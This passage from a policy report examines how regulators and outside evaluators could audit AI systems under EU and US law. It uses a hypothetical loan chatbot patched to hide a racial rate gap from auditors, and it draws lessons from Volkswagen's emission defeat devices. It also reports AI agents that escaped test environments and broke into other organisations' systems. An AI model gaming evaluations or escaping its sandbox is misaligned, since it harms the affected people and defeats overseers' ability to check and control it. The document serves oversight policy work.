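Timing also affects what an audit can catch. A developer that chooses when to invite an evaluator may wait until it expects a good result. A fixed schedule removes that choice but gives the developer time to prepare. Charnock and colleagues point out that nuclear and food inspectors make unannounced visits for this reason, though surprise visits to an AI developer could be costly if staff had to drop their work or pause a large training run.

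Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment, with public reports at least every quarter. Evaluators who are always present can see a patch when the developer makes it and check later that it still works. But they may also grow too friendly with the people they assess. Rotating staff and having colleagues outside the company review the findings would both reduce this risk.

### Confidentiality and the right to publish

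Developers' fear of leaks is reasonable. Apollo Research distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from those that fit in a few sentences, such as a training method. A developer can protect the first kind by limiting how much data leaves its computers. Evaluators can remember the second kind, so the developer has to rely on confidentiality agreements and perhaps a waiting period before an evaluator joins a competitor. Charnock and colleagues add that sharing internal documents may make it easier for a court to demand them.

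Bucknall, Trager and Osborne point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) that evaluators have secrets too, such as their test questions. Embedding evaluators with a developer can make these secrets harder to protect. Transluce's staff will use devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides, so OpenAI could in principle see any private questions they bring.

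The main argument for a right to publish is that the public otherwise has only the developer's word. Researchers have also objected that what companies call trade secrets is often the information that reveals a risk. The loan company, for example, could claim that its filter rules were commercially sensitive, even though those rules might be the only proof that it had masked the gap.

A veto would also distort the public record. Suppose ten evaluators review a developer and three find serious faults. If the developer blocks those three reports, readers see only the seven that found none. Charnock and colleagues describe an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings but still require the review's purpose and dates to become public. Readers would then at least know that three reports were missing.

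Narrow redactions are a better compromise. Evaluators can keep control of the conclusions, state whether the redactions weaken them, and give the full report to someone outside the company's management. They should always be free to publish which versions they tested, when, and what access the developer refused. These details tell competitors little, and readers need them to judge whether a later patch has made the result out of date.

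OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to justify. Such models include the kind of unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face's systems, and testing them early is one of the main reasons to embed evaluators. If Transluce finds a fault in one, it can tell OpenAI and the board committee, but it can tell the public only if the same fault appears in a released model.

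## Legal powers to inspect AI systems

A developer can decline a contract with an evaluator or let it lapse, but a law can force the developer to admit inspectors and fine it for refusing. Inspectors need more than access to catch a fault that a patch has masked. Suppose a regulator suspects that the loan chatbot still quotes higher rates to Black customers. The regulator needs to test the system that customers use, before the company learns the questions. It also needs the version from before the patch for comparison, and the power to punish the company for giving inspectors different answers from those it gives customers.

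No EU or US law in force in December 2026 clearly provides all of this for a general-purpose chatbot. EU law comes closest, through two acts.

### The Digital Services Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) regulates online platforms and search engines, and its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission added ChatGPT to this group on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) explains that the rules cover ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users, a subset of the chatbot's users. The strictest rules take effect four months after designation, around the end of December.

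Article 69 lets the Commission inspect a company's premises. Officials can copy records, bring outside experts and demand explanations of the company's algorithms. They can also question key staff, according to the text reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*. The Commission must tell the national regulator in good time before a visit, but the article doesn't require it to warn the company.

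A surprise visit is better for finding records than for testing behaviour. Inspectors at the loan company could ask to see the input filter's rules and the log of who changed them. The company would find it hard to alter those records while the inspectors were in the building, but it could still change the chatbot's answers as they typed their questions.

Article 72 allows the Commission to order access to databases and algorithms, and to make a company keep documents. In January 2026 the Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year, and later that month opened a formal investigation of the chatbot's sexualised images. Vergnolle (2026) argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that the case will show whether Europe needs more AI rules or better enforcement of those it has. A retention order stops a company from destroying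 evidence, but it can't bring back a version the company has already deleted. Article 72 also refers to documents, which may not include a working copy of an old model.

Under Article 37, the company must pay an independent firm to audit its compliance at least once a year. The company must give the auditors access to data and premises and answer their questions. The firm can't have sold the company other services in the previous year, and its fee can't depend on the result. The European Commission's detailed rules describe these audits as a way to assess compliance early. But the company chooses the firm and knows roughly when the audit will happen. ChatGPT's first audit report should be due around the end of 2027.

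Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers request data from companies through regulators, who vet the researchers and pass on their requests. The company then has 15 days to object that disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets. Regulators can also demand data for their own supervision, within a reasonable period that they set, according to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

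Advance notice does less harm to a data request than to a live test, because the data may describe what customers have already seen. A filter added today wouldn't change last month's loan conversations. If researchers could study a privacy-protected sample of those conversations, they could estimate the gap that real customers experienced, which otherwise only the developer can measure. They would have to show that the project concerned a systemic risk, which includes discrimination. For ChatGPT, they might also have to limit the project to conversations that used search.

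The European Commission has shown that it will enforce researchers' rights. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, though that case concerned posts, not an AI model.

### The Commission's power to evaluate models

The EU's 2024 AI Act covers general-purpose models directly. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises their developers, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the office can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

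The AI Office usually has to start by requesting documents and other information from a developer, which it can demand under the European Commission's *Article 91*. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Office evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards before requesting access. The access request must state its purpose and reasons and set a deadline, so the developer knows that an evaluation is coming and roughly what it is about.

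Once the deadline arrives, officials' access can include the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure. Officials can also inspect and change the system's state while they are using it, and can ask for access to everything the developer's own employees can reach. They could therefore test the loan chatbot with and without its filter. The developer must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can specify a minimum speed, which would prevent a developer from severely slowing a large test.

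The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record its access. A filter could still recognise the Commission's questions as they arrived, and officials would need technical checks to confirm that the logging was off. Running the weights on computers that the developer doesn't control would be safer, and the rules seem broad enough to allow it.

It is less clear what would happen to a developer that altered its answers during an evaluation. The Act provides fines for misleading replies to an information request and for failing to give access to a model, but it has no specific offence of showing inspectors a different system from the one customers use. The Commission could argue that a developer which served a doctored version never gave access to the model customers use, but no court has considered this argument.

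The Commission may use its evaluation power only to check whether a developer is meeting its duties under the Act or to investigate systemic risks, such as help with cyberattacks or a loss of human control. A 0.8-point gap in advice on car loans would probably not justify an evaluation on either ground.

### How the Commission has used the AI Act

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

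AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent both companies requests about the incidents. The Office sent them after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor their models' use.

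The Commission later asked for more information, according to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Formal proceedings could open in December or January. But on 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. So the Commission had not yet used its evaluation power on OpenAI or Anthropic, and the July rules on weights and logging remain untested on either company.

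Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research, and both break-ins happened during testing. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption covers such testing, the Commission could have little power over a model until its developer releases it, however dangerous the model is inside the company.

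### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) adds commitments to private evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

Signatories agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risks, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they have searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. After release, they also give some outside evaluators free access to the model, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow rules on matters such as user privacy and responsible disclosure.

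The Code also bars developers from training on an evaluator's tests without permission, but it lets them store and analyse the tests to assess and reduce systemic risk. That access is enough to write a narrow filter, which requires no training.

### Covert tests of high-risk systems

For AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, Article 74 lets national market surveillance authorities use their powers under the EU's general product safety rules. They can make unannounced inspections and obtain products under a cover identity, and the Act allows them to do both remotely. An inspector could therefore pose as an ordinary customer and send questions that the developer has no reason to recognise.

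Authorities can also examine a high-risk system's documentation and its training and test data. They can see the source code only if they need it to check compliance and have exhausted other methods or found them insufficient. A developer that gives authorities false information can be fined up to 1% of turnover or €7.5 million.

Most of these powers have little to enforce yet. A model that scores loan applicants is high-risk, and the main duties for such systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them to December 2027. Uuk gives the same date for the duty of some organisations to assess a high-risk system's effect on people's rights before using it. These rules might not cover the loan chatbot at all, because it advises borrowers and doesn't decide who gets credit.

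The EU's AI Office may already be able to test ordinary chatbots covertly for a few purposes. Article 75, as adopted in 2024, gives the office the powers of a market surveillance authority over a system whose developer also built the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The office could use those powers to check compliance with the rules for such systems, including the ban on AI "nudification" tools that took effect in the first week of December.

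The table compares the main EU powers. The fines are the maximum for refusing access, obstructing inspectors or giving them false information.

| Power | What it opens to outsiders | Must the company get notice? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA data access (Article 40) | Data about the service | Yes | 6% of turnover |
| DSA audit (37) | Data, premises and staff | Yes | 6% |
| DSA inspection (69) | Premises, records and explanations of algorithms | No | 1% |
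| DSA monitoring (72) | Databases and algorithms | Yes, through an order | 1% |
| AI Act market surveillance (74) | The product, documents and data, sometimes source code | No | 1% or €7.5 million |
| AI Act information request (91) | Documents and answers to questions | Yes | 3% or €15 million |
| AI Act model evaluation (92) | The model, up to its weights | Yes | 3% or €15 million |

### State laws in the United States

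American states' binding rules for the most advanced models mainly require developers to publish and report information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to disclose how much they used outside evaluators. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law gives state officials no power to enter a company or test its models.

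SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million. A developer that hid a dangerous ability and then published a report denying it could break this rule. The rule wouldn't cover the loan company, because its fault falls far short of the law's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

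New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. Developers can predict the date of an annual audit, so its ability to detect masking will depend on how much auditors can test between visits and whether they can choose their own questions.

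Federal agencies have older powers that can apply to AI companies. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test the effects of companion chatbots on children. As with the EU's information requests, officials received the companies' own descriptions of their products.

### The White House accord and bills in Congress

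Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised the White House that they will hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to form internal safety teams by that date and to set minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract that gave its auditor very little access.

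Congress is considering stronger measures, but none is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Only the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Outside scrutiny |
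|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Binding and in force | Published reports, with no inspections |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, applies from January 2027 | Published frameworks and incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, with audits from 2028 | Annual independent audits |
| White House accord | Voluntary | An outside auditor, with no set scope |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Evaluations before a regulator that could block models |
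| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies |

Permanent government evaluators would avoid the problem of announcing a visit. Because they would work under a statute, a developer couldn't end or narrow their access, as it can with evaluators it admits by private agreement. But they would still need independent evidence that the system they tested was the one customers were using.

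### Duties to record changes

An unannounced inspector may still arrive after the patch and have to rely on records. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation, including a description of relevant changes, for ten years and the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. Under the Code of Practice, signatories keep earlier versions of their documentation on general-purpose models for ten years.

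California requires a new transparency report when a developer releases a substantially modified frontier model. A developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. It can redact trade secrets from published documents but must keep the full text for five years.

These duties require developers to keep descriptions of their systems, but none clearly requires them to keep an old version that inspectors can run. The duties also do not cover every small change. A filter that deletes names from loan questions might not count as a substantial modification of a model, even though it completely changes the result of a name-swap audit. A better rule for auditing would require developers to keep a dated log of every change to the deployed system and enough of the old system to run it again.

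The Commission's procedural rules suggest how long developers should keep old versions of their systems. The Commission can fine a developer up to five years after an offence, and this period restarts when the Commission requests information or access. A developer that deletes old versions after a year may therefore destroy evidence while it can still be fined.

### What car regulators learned from Volkswagen

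Car regulators have faced a similar problem. Before 2015, European and American authorities judged exhaust emissions mainly from laboratory tests with published driving patterns. The European test ran a car on rollers for about 20 minutes. Volkswagen installed software in about 11 million diesel cars that recognised a test and turned up the emission controls. The US Environmental Protection Agency listed the clues the software used, such as the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had been running, in its notice of violation of 18 September 2015. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

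The evidence of this came from road tests. More laboratory tests of the same kind wouldn't have exposed it. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson and colleagues at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One car exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by 5 to 20, while the third was generally within it.

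Volkswagen then recalled cars in December 2014 for a software patch that it said would solve the problem. California's regulator tested the updated cars in the laboratory and on the road and found little improvement, but the tests didn't reveal why. Volkswagen admitted to the test-cheating software only in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesel models for sale without an explanation.

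The EU made three main changes:

- Since September 2017, new types of car have had to pass a test on public roads. It lasts 90 to 120 minutes and covers city, country and motorway driving.
- Manufacturers must tell the approval authority about software that changes how the emission controls work.
- Since September 2020, national authorities have had to test cars already on sale, at least one for every 40,000 new registrations. The Commission can run its own tests and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car.

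Road tests vary too much for a car's software to detect them from a fixed speed pattern or an unmoving steering wheel, so a manufacturer that wants to be sure of passing has to control emissions across most normal driving. But the test rules limit temperature and altitude, and a car may pollute more outside those limits.

Regulators can do something similar with a chatbot by asking it realistic questions from ordinary accounts. But three advantages of road testing don't carry over. An inspector can rent a car without telling the manufacturer and keep it locked in a garage until the case is over, whereas every question to a closed model goes to its developer, which can change the system before the next one. Old cars also stay on the road for years, so an inspector who thinks of a better test can still find the original product. And emissions law sets a limit in milligrams per kilometre, while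 no law sets a limit for gaps in loan advice.

The law on "defeat devices" may be a more useful model than the road test. EU law already banned parts that weaken emission controls in normal driving, so authorities could penalize a manufacturer for the software itself once they found it. A similar AI rule could ban developers from treating suspected auditors differently and require them to disclose any component that changes answers depending on who is asking.

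Such a rule would need exceptions, since developers have good reasons to restrict accounts that look dangerous or to test an update on some customers first. Car makers stretched an exception meant to protect engines. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Volkswagen software that kept one emission control fully effective only between 15 and 33°C and below 1,000 metres. AI developers would probably test the limits of a security exception in the same way.

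### How much notice a developer needs

A chatbot's developer can add a filter in minutes, whereas repairing a car model can take months. Shortening the notice of an evaluation from a month to a day therefore achieves little if the developer knows what officials will ask. Even with no notice, the developer can recognize the test from the first few questions if they come from a government account.

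Regulators could use the notice by testing before and after giving it. Officials would first question the loan chatbot from ordinary accounts and save the dated answers. They would then announce the evaluation and ask comparable questions through the official channel. If the gap was 0.8 points in the first test and zero in the second, the company had either changed the system in between or was treating officials differently. A third round from ordinary accounts would help show which had happened, and the company would have to produce records of any change.

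The AI Act's evaluation article neither mentions covert tests nor rules them out. The Commission can buy a subscription like anyone else, but a developer might challenge evidence that officials gathered under false names or in breach of the developer's terms of use. An explicit power, like the one market surveillance authorities have, would settle whether officials may gather evidence this way.

### Trade secrets, expertise and security

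The Commission's rules address much of developers' concern that inspectors could leak valuable information. Outside experts must keep what they learn confidential and have adequate security, and the Commission must follow a set procedure before disclosing a company's secrets. A developer that claims secrecy may have to justify the claim for each document and describe what it has removed. If it doesn't, the Commission can treat the information as not confidential. These requirements are stricter for developers than a contract that lets them veto a report. However, independent researchers may never see the evidence, and would then have to trust the Commission as they now have to trust the developer.

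Regulators may also lack the skill to find a hidden patch, even with full access. Uuk describes an open letter in which several campaign groups and researchers, including Stuart Russell, argue that the Act's most demanding duties still depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing and can bring in outside experts.

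Finding independent experts may be difficult. The Commission must consider whether a candidate has had a contract with any developer in the past 12 months. That is a sensible precaution, but METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have recent agreements with OpenAI, and few other groups have experience inside a leading developer. Brundage and colleagues think private auditors could spare governments from supplying all the expertise themselves. They propose a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, with government approval of its standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

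Security is the strongest reason to limit access, so officials should ask for a copy of the weights only when remote tests can't answer their question. The Commission's power to switch off logging also creates a security risk, because the logs might reveal that someone had stolen an inspector's password. To reduce that risk, the Commission could keep its own record of every session and show it to the developer after the evaluation, with the questions removed.
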